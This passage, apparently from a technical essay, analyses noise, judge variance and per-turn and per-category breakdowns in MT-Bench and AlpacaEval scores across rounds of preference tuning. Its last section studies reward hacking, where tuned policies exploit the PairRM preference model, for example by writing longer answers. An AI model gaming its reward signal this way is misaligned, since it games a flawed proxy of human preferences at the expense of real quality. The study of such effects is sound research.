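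Both falls are measured from the same starting score of 7.51. If the starting model scored unusually high by chance, both falls would look larger than they were, so the fall under iterative DPO does not independently confirm the other.

### Scoring the same model twice

One way to estimate measurement error is to compare a model with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this in a null test, which compares two samples of answers from one model, so any difference must come from the measurement. Two papers on preference tuning happened to make a similar comparison by scoring Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on MT-Bench. Wu and colleagues reported a score of 7.51, and He and colleagues reported 7.64.

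The gap of 0.13 is more than 40% of the SPPO fall and larger than SPPO's final gain. The first-turn averages differed by 0.30 (7.78 and 8.08), though the model hadn't changed. Each of these averages covers only 80 marks, so it should vary more than the full score. The papers may also have used different versions of GPT-4 as the judge, and one pair of scores isn't enough to separate the effect of a different judge from chance. The starting model scored higher in the second test, so there is no sign that its first score was lucky.

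The effect of changing the judge is clearer on AlpacaEval. Chen and colleagues scored their first-round S-SPPO model with two versions of the GPT-4 Turbo judge and got length-controlled win rates of 24.28% and 28.34%. The answers averaged 2,039 characters both times, so both judges probably scored the same answers, and the judge alone could account for the shift of about four points. The first-round SPPO model on Mistral showed a similar difference, with 24.79% in the original paper and 28.80% when Chen and colleagues tested it with the second version of the judge, but its answers also differed in average length between the two tests.

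The shift between judges varied by round, so it doesn't cancel when rounds are compared, as a constant shift would. For S-SPPO on Mistral, the win rate was 4.06 points higher under the new judge in the first round, 6.67 in the second and 5.29 in the third. If a team had scored the second round with the new judge and the third with the old one, the win rate would have appeared to fall from 34.89% to 30.84%, although it rose every round under either judge.

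Wu and colleagues identify their MT-Bench judge only as GPT-4. If the judge's version changed between scoring the starting model and scoring the first tuned model, that could have created or enlarged the dip, though nothing in their results suggests this happened. A research team can rule it out by saving every model's answers and scoring them all in one session with a fixed version of the judge.

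### How consistent judges are

Even a fixed judge may mark the same answer differently each time. The 2025 paper *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* reports that the same model often received different marks on a single MT-Bench item. The paper therefore treats AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard as more trustworthy, and reports MT-Bench mainly because earlier work used it. Variation on single items is weaker evidence that the average is unreliable, because independent errors partly cancel across the judge's 160 marks.

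Repeated scoring of identical answers suggests that the remaining error can be small. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests safety in conversations about images, had its judge score the same answers three times. The average scores varied little compared with the gaps between models. However, successive rounds of one model usually differ by less than separate models do.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sampled 200 examples per task and had GPT-4o mini judge each one ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. That is narrow enough to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so the paper advises reading the results as broad tiers.

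MT-Bench has the same limitation. It separates few of the leading models, even though Li and colleagues found that its ranking had an 89.9% correlation with Chatbot Arena's.

Much larger swings appear when both the answers and the marking criteria change. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 full runs of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks on which models use software tools. The same configuration scored from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. In each run, the model attempted the tasks again and the evaluator wrote new key points for judging the attempts. This spread is a reason for caution about language-model judging in general, but it is a poor estimate of MT-Bench's error because MT-Bench keeps its instructions and reference answers fixed.

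Messing (2026) argues in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary error bars leave out much of the measurement error, including the effect of prompt wording. In a reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals were widened to include the missing error, all 16 pairs overlapped. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Messing's finding that typical reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, which means the true standard error is about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one.

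Multiplying the MT-Bench error by those factors would probably overcorrect. When two rounds share a judge and the same instructions, some of the omitted variation affects both scores equally and cancels. It doesn't cancel if tuning changes the style of the answers in a way that lowers one judge's scores but not another's. Messing projects that averaging over several judges reduces variance more than any other single change. It would also show whether a fall depends on using GPT-4 as the judge.

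### What repeated runs can fix

Researchers can reduce random variation from sampled answers by having the model answer every question several times. In Miller's example, answers are either right or wrong and question difficulty is spread evenly. Sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. Further repeats can't bring the reduction above two thirds, because the variance due to the choice of questions remains.

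Tests on real benchmarks seem to disagree about how much repeated runs help. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou (2026) ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each. Repetition could narrow the confidence interval for a model's score by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Wang, however, found that reducing answer noise can make comparisons several times more sensitive.

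Zhou's ceiling applies to one model's score, where the varying difficulty of the problems causes a large part of the error, while Wang's gain applies to paired differences, where much of that variation cancels and most of the remaining error is answer noise. In the SWE-bench Verified comparison, the difference between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task and 3.5 when Wang averaged the results over five consecutive checkpoints. A comparison between SPPO rounds is also a paired difference between similar models, so repeated answers should help considerably.

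Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it picks its most probable token every time, may reduce variation between runs with less computation. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (2024) found that a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed reduced variation for many models. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores. At zero, a model may always get right a question it normally answers correctly 60% of the time, and always get wrong one it normally answers correctly 40% of the time. Reruns then give the same score, but the differences between questions grow, which in one of Miller's examples triples the smallest variance a researcher can achieve. The test also measures the model at a temperature that users may not have.

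### Another training run

More answers from the same checkpoint can't show what a second training run would have produced. The closest to a repeat of Wu et al.'s iterative DPO run is He et al.'s, which started from the same model and also used PairRM and UltraFeedback prompts. After one round, He et al.'s model scored 7.63 on MT-Bench, 0.01 below its starting score, while Wu et al.'s had dropped by 0.49.

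Chance in training is unlikely to explain all of that gap. The first-round model from He and colleagues wrote answers averaging 2,369 characters on AlpacaEval, against 1,723 for the model from Wu and colleagues, so the settings probably differed. The scores also fell in different rounds. The model from He and colleagues lost points in the second and third rounds, when the model from Wu and colleagues gained slightly. Iterative DPO on this model therefore does not reliably cause an immediate drop on MT-Bench.

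Wu and colleagues nearly repeated their main SPPO run by training a second series, in which they estimated each win rate from the two kept answers instead of all five. Its length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were 23.85%, 26.91% and 28.26%, each within one percentage point of the main run's. Such similar results despite the change of method suggest that SPPO training produces fairly repeatable AlpacaEval scores. Wu and colleagues give no MT-Bench scores for the second series, so we can't tell from it whether the dip would recur.

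A direct test is to repeat the training and change only the seed. *CaveBench* (2026) does this for two preference-tuning methods on Qwen3.5-9B, using questions about sequences of physical events. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2% overall. The two KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3% overall, and 35.0% and 41.5% on sequences of four events. One method's repeatability is therefore a poor guide to another's, and a stable overall score can hide changes on particular kinds of question. Two seeds are also too few to estimate how much scores usually vary.

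### Picking the best checkpoint

Developers often save several checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. This favours better models, but also those whose scores are too high by chance. Suppose several checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent error of 0.12 (an error of 0.17 in the difference between two scores). On average, the best of three will score about 0.10 above its true level, the best of five about 0.14 and the best of ten about 0.18. All three of these errors exceed SPPO's final gain of 0.08.

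Picking the best of several checkpoints can also create a false fall. If a team picks the best of five in one round and tests only one in the next, a true gain of 0.1 would on average look like a small loss. If it picks from five in every round, the inflation roughly cancels between tuned models but still exaggerates their gain over a starting model tested once. Scoring the chosen checkpoint again with new answers removes most of the inflation, but not any part that comes from the particular questions.

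Interconnects described it as common for research labs to quickly pick the model with the highest MT-Bench score. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) built this kind of selection into its method, using MT-Bench scores to judge candidate loss functions during an automated search. The best score in such a search is partly luck, so the chosen loss function needs to be tested on other questions.

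This bias probably didn't cause the SPPO dip. Wu and colleagues chose their settings with PairRM rather than MT-Bench, so a checkpoint with a lucky MT-Bench score had no direct advantage.

The SPPO series is also a selected example in another way, since it attracts attention partly because of its unexplained dip. Researchers have published many such series, and chance will tend to have enlarged the most striking fall among them. A repeat of the SPPO run would therefore probably show a first-round fall somewhat smaller than 0.30, even if part of the fall is real.

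## Breaking the average down by turn and category

A drop of 0.30 in the average of MT-Bench's 160 marks could come from a small loss on most questions or a large loss on a few. Wu and colleagues published separate averages for the first and second turns, and other teams have published them by turn or for groups of categories. Comparing these averages between rounds shows where a series lost points, but each covers fewer marks than the full score, so chance affects it more.

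The comparison relies on a simple identity. Suppose a benchmark's marks fall into groups, and group k has an average of a_k and makes up a fraction w_k of all the marks. The overall average A is the sum of w_k × a_k over the groups. The questions stay the same from round to round, so the fractions do too, and

$$\Delta A = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta a_k$$

where Δ stands for the change between two models. On MT-Bench, w is 1/2 for each turn and 1/8 for each category.

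Dividing one group's term by the total gives that group's share of the change. Shares are easy to read when every group moves the same way. When groups move in opposite directions, one group's share can exceed 100%, and when the total change is close to zero, the shares become huge and uninformative. In these cases, giving the contributions in points is better.

The identity is exact for any plain average, including MT-Bench's score and AlpacaEval's raw win rate. Arena-Hard's score comes from a Bradley-Terry fit to all the judgments, so its parts may not add up exactly.

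### First and second turns

The table gives the scores by turn for seven series. APO, which He and colleagues introduced, runs DPO in rounds and pushes the model further in the direction of its latest update before the next round. It shares its first-round model with their iterative DPO run, so the two series differ only from round two on.

| Series | Turn | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
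| SPPO on Mistral | First | 7.78 | 7.63 | 7.90 | 7.84 |
| | Second | 7.25 | 6.79 | 7.08 | 7.34 |
| Iterative DPO on Mistral, Wu and colleagues | First | 7.78 | 7.45 | 7.57 | 7.49 |
| | Second | 7.25 | 6.58 | 6.56 | 6.69 |
| S-SPPO on Mistral | First | 7.78 | 7.84 | 8.04 | 7.96 |
| | Second | 7.25 | 7.26 | 7.05 | 7.36 |
| Iterative DPO on Mistral, He and colleagues | First | 8.08 | 7.98 | 7.80 | 7.61 |
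| | Second | 7.20 | 7.29 | 7.26 | 7.25 |
| APO on Mistral | First | 8.08 | 7.98 | 7.95 | 7.72 |
| | Second | 7.20 | 7.29 | 7.26 | 7.33 |
| SPPO on Llama | First | – | 8.29 | 8.33 | 8.36 |
| | Second | – | 7.73 | 7.61 | 7.49 |
| S-SPPO on Llama | First | – | 8.20 | 8.60 | 8.54 |
| | Second | – | 7.85 | 7.82 | 7.90 |

In SPPO's first round on Mistral, the first-turn score fell by 0.15 and the second-turn score by 0.46. The overall score is the average of the two, so these falls contributed 0.075 and 0.23 to its drop of about 0.30. The second turn therefore accounts for about three quarters of the drop.

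In round two, the first-turn score rose by 0.27 and the second-turn score by 0.29. That put the first turn 0.12 above its starting score but left the second 0.17 below. The model's overall score was still slightly lower than the starting model's, entirely because of its follow-up answers. In round three, the second turn gained another 0.26 while the first fell by 0.06.

This pattern fits the rising scores on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, which have no second turn. The first-turn loss of 0.15 doesn't fit as well, but it is small for an average over 80 marks.

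The second turn also accounts for two thirds of the first-round fall in Wu and colleagues' iterative DPO run. The second-turn score never recovered, and after three rounds it was 0.56 below its starting value, while the first-turn score was 0.29 below.

Between rounds one and three of SPPO on Llama, the first-turn MT-Bench score rose by 0.07 and the second-turn score fell by 0.24. Arena-Hard scores also fell over those rounds, but the first turn of MT-Bench also uses single prompts, so its rise makes a general problem with single prompts less likely. Either the Arena-Hard loss has a separate cause, perhaps chance, or it affects only the harder technical prompts in that benchmark.

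S-SPPO finished the Llama series 0.29 ahead of SPPO, leading by 0.18 on the first turn and 0.41 on the second, so most of its advantage came from follow-up answers. On Mistral, Chen and colleagues reported an average of 7.55 for S-SPPO in both round one and round two, because a 0.20 rise on the first turn offset a 0.21 fall on the second. That second-turn loss was nearly half as large as SPPO's.

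### Runs in which the second turn holds up

The iterative DPO run by He and colleagues had the reverse pattern. Its first-turn score fell every round, by 0.47 in total, while its second-turn score ended 0.05 higher than it started. Wu and colleagues' run, which had a very similar set-up, finished with a similar first-turn score (7.49 against 7.61) but a much lower second-turn score (6.69 against 7.25).

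Snorkel's final DPO model, trained from the same starting model, scored 7.83 on the first turn and 7.33 on the second, both slightly higher than the starting model's scores. Iterative DPO with PairRM therefore doesn't necessarily make second-turn answers worse.

Some of the contrast comes from the starting scores. Wu and colleagues scored the same untuned model 0.30 lower on the first turn than He and colleagues did, and 0.05 higher on the second. If we compare SPPO's first-round model with He and colleagues' starting scores, its score falls by 0.45 on the first turn and 0.41 on the second, an almost even split. Mixing two teams' scores is a poor way to measure a fall, but it shows how much the three-quarters share depends on one starting score.

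Comparisons that leave out the starting model avoid this problem. From round one to round three, SPPO on Mistral gained 0.21 on the first turn and 0.55 on the second, so most of the recovery came from follow-up answers. The first-turn score of He and colleagues' DPO model fell by 0.37 between the same rounds, so a starting model that happened to score high can't fully explain the decline.

Chance could also explain the difference between the turns in SPPO's first round. The change in the overall average has an estimated standard error of 0.11 to 0.17. If the errors in the two turns were independent, the difference between their changes would have twice that standard error, or 0.22 to 0.34, and the measured difference of 0.31 would be 0.9 to 1.4 standard errors. Errors on the two turns of a question are probably positively correlated, which would make the comparison more precise. With a correlation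 of 0.5, the difference would be 1.6 to 2.4 standard errors. The second turn probably did fall more, but one run isn't enough to establish it.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes four rounds of DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct in which the model ranked its own answers to 5,000 new single-turn prompts per round. In the first two rounds, the model also learned from comparisons between its own judgments, to make it a better judge. Its first-turn score on MT-Bench rose from 8.319 to 8.738 by the last round, while its second-turn score fell by no more than 0.1. The average therefore rose by at least about 0.16, even as the gap between the turns widened.

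The paper also tests a version without the training in judgment. That version typically lost more than 0.2 on the second turn without gaining on the first, which lowers the average by more than 0.1. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval still rose every round, from 26.93% after the first to 35.49% after the fourth. The benchmarks disagreed in the same way in SPPO's first round, which used a different preference model and starting model, and the loss was also in the second turn. A weaker second turn is therefore a common result of tuning on single prompts, but the runs by He and colleagues and by Snorkel show that it isn't inevitable.

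### Maths, coding and reasoning

The breakdown by category gives a different picture of He and colleagues' results. Their five general categories are writing, roleplay, extraction, STEM and humanities. The average for maths, coding and reasoning follows from the general average and the overall one:

$$\text{technical average} = \frac{8 \times \text{all eight} - 5 \times \text{general five}}{3}$$

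For the starting model, this is (8 × 7.64 − 5 × 9.14)/3, or 5.14. The published scores are rounded to two decimal places, so the results below could be off by about 0.02. The same formula works for each turn separately.

| Model | All eight | General five | Technical three | Technical, first turn | Technical, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7.64 | 9.14 | 5.14 | 5.85 | 4.43 |
| Round 1, DPO and APO | 7.63 | 9.31 | 4.83 | 5.35 | 4.34 |
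| Round 2, DPO | 7.52 | 9.17 | 4.77 | 5.20 | 4.39 |
| Round 3, DPO | 7.43 | 9.14 | 4.58 | 4.91 | 4.27 |
| Round 2, APO | 7.60 | 9.40 | 4.60 | 5.27 | 3.98 |
| Round 3, APO | 7.53 | 9.57 | 4.13 | 4.44 | 3.81 |

Under iterative DPO, the general average started and ended at 9.14, while the technical average fell by 0.56. The technical categories make up three eighths of the overall score, so their decline accounts for its entire 0.21 fall. In the first round, the published average slipped only from 7.64 to 7.63 because the general categories added 0.11 and the technical ones subtracted 0.12.

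APO moved the two groups further apart. Its general average rose by 0.43 over three rounds, adding 0.27 to the overall score, while its technical average fell by 1.01, subtracting 0.38. The overall score therefore fell by 0.11, even though the model had improved in the categories its developers cared about most.

Splitting the scores by both turn and category also helps explain the first-turn drop in He and colleagues' DPO run. Technical questions (maths, coding and reasoning) account for 0.35 of the 0.47 lost, and general questions for the other 0.12. On general questions, the second-turn score rose by 0.18 under DPO and by 0.58 under APO, whereas the same kind of training seemed to harm follow-up answers on those subjects in Wu and colleagues' run.

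### Can saturation lower an average?

He et al. attributed APO's falling average mainly to saturation in the categories where their method did well. They argued that the model, with a general average of 9.57 out of 10, had little room left to improve in those categories, so its weakness in subjects it hadn't been trained on affected the average more.

The overall score fell to 7.53 because the technical average dropped from 5.14 to 4.13. If the technical average had stayed at 5.14 while the general average rose to 9.57, the overall score would have risen to 7.91. A ceiling on scores can limit a gain but can't cause a loss. A change in weights doesn't explain the fall either, since the technical categories make up three eighths of the marks in every round.

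The argument does explain why the general gains failed to offset the technical loss. With the technical average at 4.13, the general average would have needed to reach about 9.75 to bring the overall average back to 7.64, which is barely possible on a ten-point scale. On a scale with more room at the top, the judge might have recorded a larger general improvement, which might have kept the overall average from falling and hidden the technical loss.

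He et al. also noted that UltraFeedback isn't designed for maths and coding, and that the model never saw correct answers. This would explain a lack of improvement on maths and coding questions, but a decline needs a further explanation, such as an effect of training on other kinds of prompts.

The decision to report the general categories separately is reasonable, since MT-Bench already gives its judge different instructions for maths, coding and reasoning. However, the full score is still needed to tell whether a model got worse, because the general average leaves out the categories where the loss occurred.

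### A series in which both groups improved

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports the same two groups of categories for a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, and gives the technical average directly. Weighting that average by three and the general average by five reproduces every overall score in the paper's table to within rounding.

| Model | All eight | Technical three | General five |
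|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 6.85 | 3.93 | 8.60 |
| M1, supervised with examples of judging | 6.78 | 3.83 | 8.55 |
| M2, after the first round of DPO | 7.01 | 4.05 | 8.79 |
| M3, after the second round of DPO | 7.25 | 4.17 | 9.10 |

M1 and the baseline are two versions of supervised fine-tuning, although the paper calls M1 its first iteration, which makes the series look like another dip and recovery. M1's training data included examples of how to judge answers, and preference tuning began only after M1. The difference of 0.07 between M1 and the baseline therefore doesn't show whether a round of DPO can lower the score.

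Over the two rounds of DPO, the technical average rose by 0.34 and the general average by 0.55. The technical categories contributed 0.13 of the overall gain of 0.47. They lagged behind the general ones, as they did in He and colleagues' runs, but they improved.

The papers differ in too many ways to say why. The Llama model was ten times larger than the Mistral models, started from a lower technical score, and ranked its own answers. It trained on about 4,000 pairs in the first round of DPO and 7,000 in the second, while the Mistral runs used roughly 20,000 prompts a round. The comparison does show that preference tuning doesn't always lower MT-Bench's technical average.

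The same model's score on GSM8K, a maths test with known answers, fell from 60.27% for M1 to 59.29% for M2 and 57.70% for M3. Both results can be right, because MT-Bench's technical categories cover coding and reasoning as well as maths, and its judge gives marks for explanation as well as correctness. But the rise in the MT-Bench average doesn't prove that the model got better at maths.

### What GSM8K adds to the SPPO case

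Wu and colleagues did not publish MT-Bench scores by category, so their results can't show whether maths, coding and reasoning caused the SPPO dip. Their scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which weights its six tests equally, offer a partial check.

Their iterative DPO run lost 1.22 points on the leaderboard average over three rounds. GSM8K fell by 9.63 points, which lowered the average by 1.61, while the other five tests together raised it by 0.39. Snorkel's model also fell on GSM8K, from 41.93% to 36.77%, even though its MT-Bench score ended slightly above the starting model's.

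Including the technical averages from He and colleagues, some measure of technical skill fell in three DPO runs from the same Mistral model. The three results together are better evidence of a real loss than any one score. In Snorkel's case, the loss appeared without a fall in the MT-Bench average.

In SPPO's first round, its GSM8K score rose from 41.93% to 43.82% while its MT-Bench score fell by 0.30. For the three technical categories (maths, coding and reasoning) to have caused that whole fall, their average would have had to drop by 0.8 points. A single category would have had to drop by 2.4. The GSM8K result makes a large loss in maths unlikely, though coding and reasoning could still have declined.

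SPPO's leaderboard average fell by 0.35 between rounds two and three, and a drop of 1.67 points on the maths benchmark GSM8K accounts for about four fifths of that. So maths contributed most to this late decline but probably not to the early MT-Bench dip, which is another reason to doubt that one loss of ability explains both.

A rising average can hide a loss in the same way. On Llama, SPPO's leaderboard average rose by 1.92 points over three rounds, while GSM8K fell every round, from 75.89% to 74.91%. More than half of the gain in the average came from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, which rose by 6.39 points.

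### How uncertain category scores are

Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions. If the change in a question's two-turn average has a standard deviation of 1.5, one of the values used earlier for the whole benchmark, the 95% interval for the change in a category's average is about ±0.93, or a little wider with the usual small-sample correction. A half-point change in a single category is therefore weak evidence of a real change in performance.

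Combining the three technical categories gives 30 questions and an interval of about ±0.54. The fall of 0.56 in He and colleagues' DPO run would be just large enough to rule out chance at that level. But the interval assumes a standard deviation of 1.5, which may be too low for maths and coding, where one mistake can ruin an answer. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the interval is ±0.72, and the fall could be due to chance.

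APO's fall of 1.01 is harder to dismiss as noise. It would stay outside the interval unless the standard deviation exceeded about 2.8, which would take something like a third of the technical questions moving by nearly five points. The technical average also fell in every round of both series. If the four scores in one series differed only by independent random errors of the same typical size, they would come out in descending order only one time in 24. The second series adds less evidence than it seems to, because it shares its first two scores with the first.

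The wrong reference answers that NVIDIA found in these categories could also distort the scores, because a model that learned to solve an affected problem correctly might lose marks for it. The drops on GSM8K in the other DPO runs suggest this isn't the main explanation here, but anyone using the original reference answers should check the technical questions by hand.

Testing many categories also makes it more likely that at least one will appear to change significantly by chance. If tuning changed nothing and each of the eight categories had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be at least one false positive about 34% of the time. Testing all eight after each of three rounds would raise that to about 71% if the tests were independent.

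The worst category is especially misleading. With a standard deviation of 1.5 and no real change in any category, the one that fell furthest would still appear to have lost about 0.67 points on average. A researcher who looked for a reason for this drop could usually think of one. The Bonferroni correction guards against mistaking such chance drops for real ones by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With eight categories, a single category would have to change by about 1.3 points to count as statistically significant.

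It is better to choose a few groups before looking at the scores. MT-Bench offers two natural choices, the two turns and the split between technical and general categories. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* had already used the second grouping before He and colleagues published their results, so they did not invent it to suit their own scores. A researcher who chooses groups afterwards can still form a hypothesis from them, but needs new questions to test it.

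AlpacaEval has more questions, but some of its categories are too small to score reliably. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* used GPT-4 to propose up to 20 categories and sort the 805 instructions into them. The largest category, science, technology and engineering, has 134 instructions, maths and logical reasoning has 52, sports has 12 and strategy has two. If each comparison counts as a win or a loss, a model that wins about 20% of them has a 95% interval of about ±3 percentage points on the full benchmark, ±11 on the maths category and ±23 on sports.

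The paper found gains in most categories but not in maths and logical reasoning, which agrees with the smaller technical gains on MT-Bench. That category is small enough that a rise of several points in its win rate could have gone undetected.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* used the same categories but dropped two because they had fewer than ten questions. It reported improvement over the starting model in 17 of the remaining 18, with only slight gains in maths and travel. The earlier paper counted only one category that small, so the two papers apparently sorted some instructions differently. Such differences could change the result for a small category, though they matter little for a large one.

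Breakdowns that compare only the start and end of tuning can't show where scores fell in between. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) compares AlpacaEval scores by category using only each method's best round. This is a sensible way to show what a method can achieve, but it leaves out the weaker rounds that a study of falling scores would need to examine.

Even a precise breakdown doesn't show why a score fell. A lower second-turn mark could mean that the model has become worse at continuing a conversation, or that it made more mistakes in its first answer and carried them forward. To tell these apart, evaluators can give the models from before and after a round the same first answer and score only their replies to the follow-up question. The second-turn gap should disappear if the first answers caused it, and remain if the problem is how the tuned model handles the follow-up.

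## Reward hacking of the preference model

PairRM ranked every training answer in the SPPO runs, so the policy learned to write answers that PairRM ranks highly. PairRM only approximates human preferences. Where the two differ, a model can raise its PairRM score without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. If further training lowers quality while the preference model's score still rises, they call it over-optimisation. Either could lower a benchmark score after a round in which the PairRM score rose.

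### How quality rises and then falls

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which in this experiment is true quality by definition.

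Gao and colleagues optimised for the proxy score in two ways. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights so that its answers get high proxy scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both methods, they measured how far the resulting policy was from the initial one using d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 16 answers gives a d of about 1.35.

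The gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The constants α and β describe how quickly quality improves and how quickly the improvement wears off. They take different values for the two methods and for different proxies. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak:

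$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \quad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \quad R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

Quality declines beyond the peak, and the whole gain is lost at about 2.7 times the peak distance under reinforcement learning and at twice the peak distance under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. Policy size mattered less, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

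Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy's answers becoming unlike those the proxy was trained on, so that features which used to indicate quality no longer do. Random error in the proxy isn't enough to produce the decline. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any gain in the proxy's score is then real, so quality still rises whenever the proxy's score does.

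A preference model trained on more comparisons can improve a policy further, but the benefit grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived an upper limit on the gain that grows with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and found that the best achievable gain rose roughly in line with √log M, which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. The study selected or reweighted sampled answers and did not train a policy, so it is only indirect evidence about tuning in rounds. It suggests that a fixed preference model such as PairRM supports a limited total amount of optimisation across all rounds.

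DPO trains no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied whether DPO and its relatives over-optimise anyway. They used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence.

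### Why the curves don't fit the SPPO dip

Both curves bend downwards at every distance when β is positive, so once either starts to fall, it keeps falling at least as steeply. SPPO on Mistral lost 0.30 on MT-Bench in its first round. If each later round had moved the policy as much farther from the starting model as the first did, the next two scores on such a curve would be at most 6.91 and 6.61. The measured scores were 7.49 and 7.59. Given the measurement errors estimated earlier, those gaps are about two to three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain them.

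Splitting the benchmark into parts doesn't explain a fall followed by a rise, as long as the policy moves further from its starting point each round. Scores might peak early on second-turn questions and late on first-turn questions, but the sum of two curves that bend downwards also bends downwards, so it can't rise again after it falls.

The curves may be wrong very close to the starting model. The slope of the reinforcement-learning curve becomes infinite as d approaches zero, and Gao and colleagues say the formula probably doesn't hold there. They also measured quality on the same kind of prompts they used for training, whereas MT-Bench adds follow-up questions. The curves therefore can't rule out a brief initial loss from some other cause, but they make over-optimisation alone a poor explanation for a loss that later rounds repaired.

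The settings of the first SPPO round also make severe over-optimisation seem unlikely. Wu and colleagues planned 18 passes over the data, with the learning rate rising during the first tenth of the schedule, but they carried forward the model from the first pass. If training followed this schedule, the learning rate had reached only a little over half its maximum by then.

Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in k rounds, each with a freshly trained reward model. If every round covers a distance of d/k and α and β stay the same, the total gain is

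$$d(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of starting each round with a new reward model. Under these assumptions every round contributes the same gain or the same loss, so this version doesn't produce a dip and recovery either. It also doesn't describe SPPO, which kept PairRM fixed.

Over-optimisation better explains the late falls, such as IPO's on AlpacaEval. That run also provides evidence of what the model may have been exploiting.

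### Longer answers

Writing longer answers is the best-documented way for a policy to exploit a preference model. Longer answers are often better because they contain more information, so a preference model may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of a feature that stops indicating quality once training pushes it far enough. In other experiments, they saw optimised policies write very long answers even when a short one would have been better.

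A small bias can build up over rounds. In the ideal solution given earlier, each round multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose two answers are equally good, but a slight bonus for length raises the longer one's probability relative to the shorter one's by 10% each round. After three rounds, the increase is 33%. Each new model also generates the answers for the next ranking, so the preference model chooses among longer answers each time.

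The average lengths in Wu and colleagues' runs on Mistral, in characters per AlpacaEval answer, show how much this varies between methods.

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| Iterative DPO | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| IPO | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |

IPO's answers became 57% longer in the second round. Its raw win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 20.77% to 23.38%, but its length-controlled win rate, calculated from the same judge's verdicts, fell from 23.78% to 21.08%. PairRM rated each IPO model above the one before, and in round three it rated IPO's model above SPPO's. Wu and colleagues concluded that IPO had exploited a bias in PairRM towards longer answers.

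Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They tuned openchat-3.5-0106, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, using rankings from a reward model with 34 billion. They ran iterative DPO without a length penalty and with one applied from the second round on.

The penalty adds 0.02 to the quantity inside DPO's logistic function for every token by which the winner is longer than the loser. At the start of a round, a winner 50 tokens longer therefore has a margin of 1 instead of 0, which reduces the push towards it by almost 50%. For a winner 50 tokens shorter, the push is almost 50% stronger. The model still learns from both pairs, but it learns less when the winner may have been preferred for its length.

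| Model | Average length | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 6.59 |
| DPO on the first round's pairs | – | 30.4 | 29.6 | 22.1 | 6.50 |
| Three rounds without the penalty | about 5,600 | 57.6 | 45.5 | 18.1 | 6.41 |
| Three rounds with the penalty | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 | 20.7 | 7.02 |

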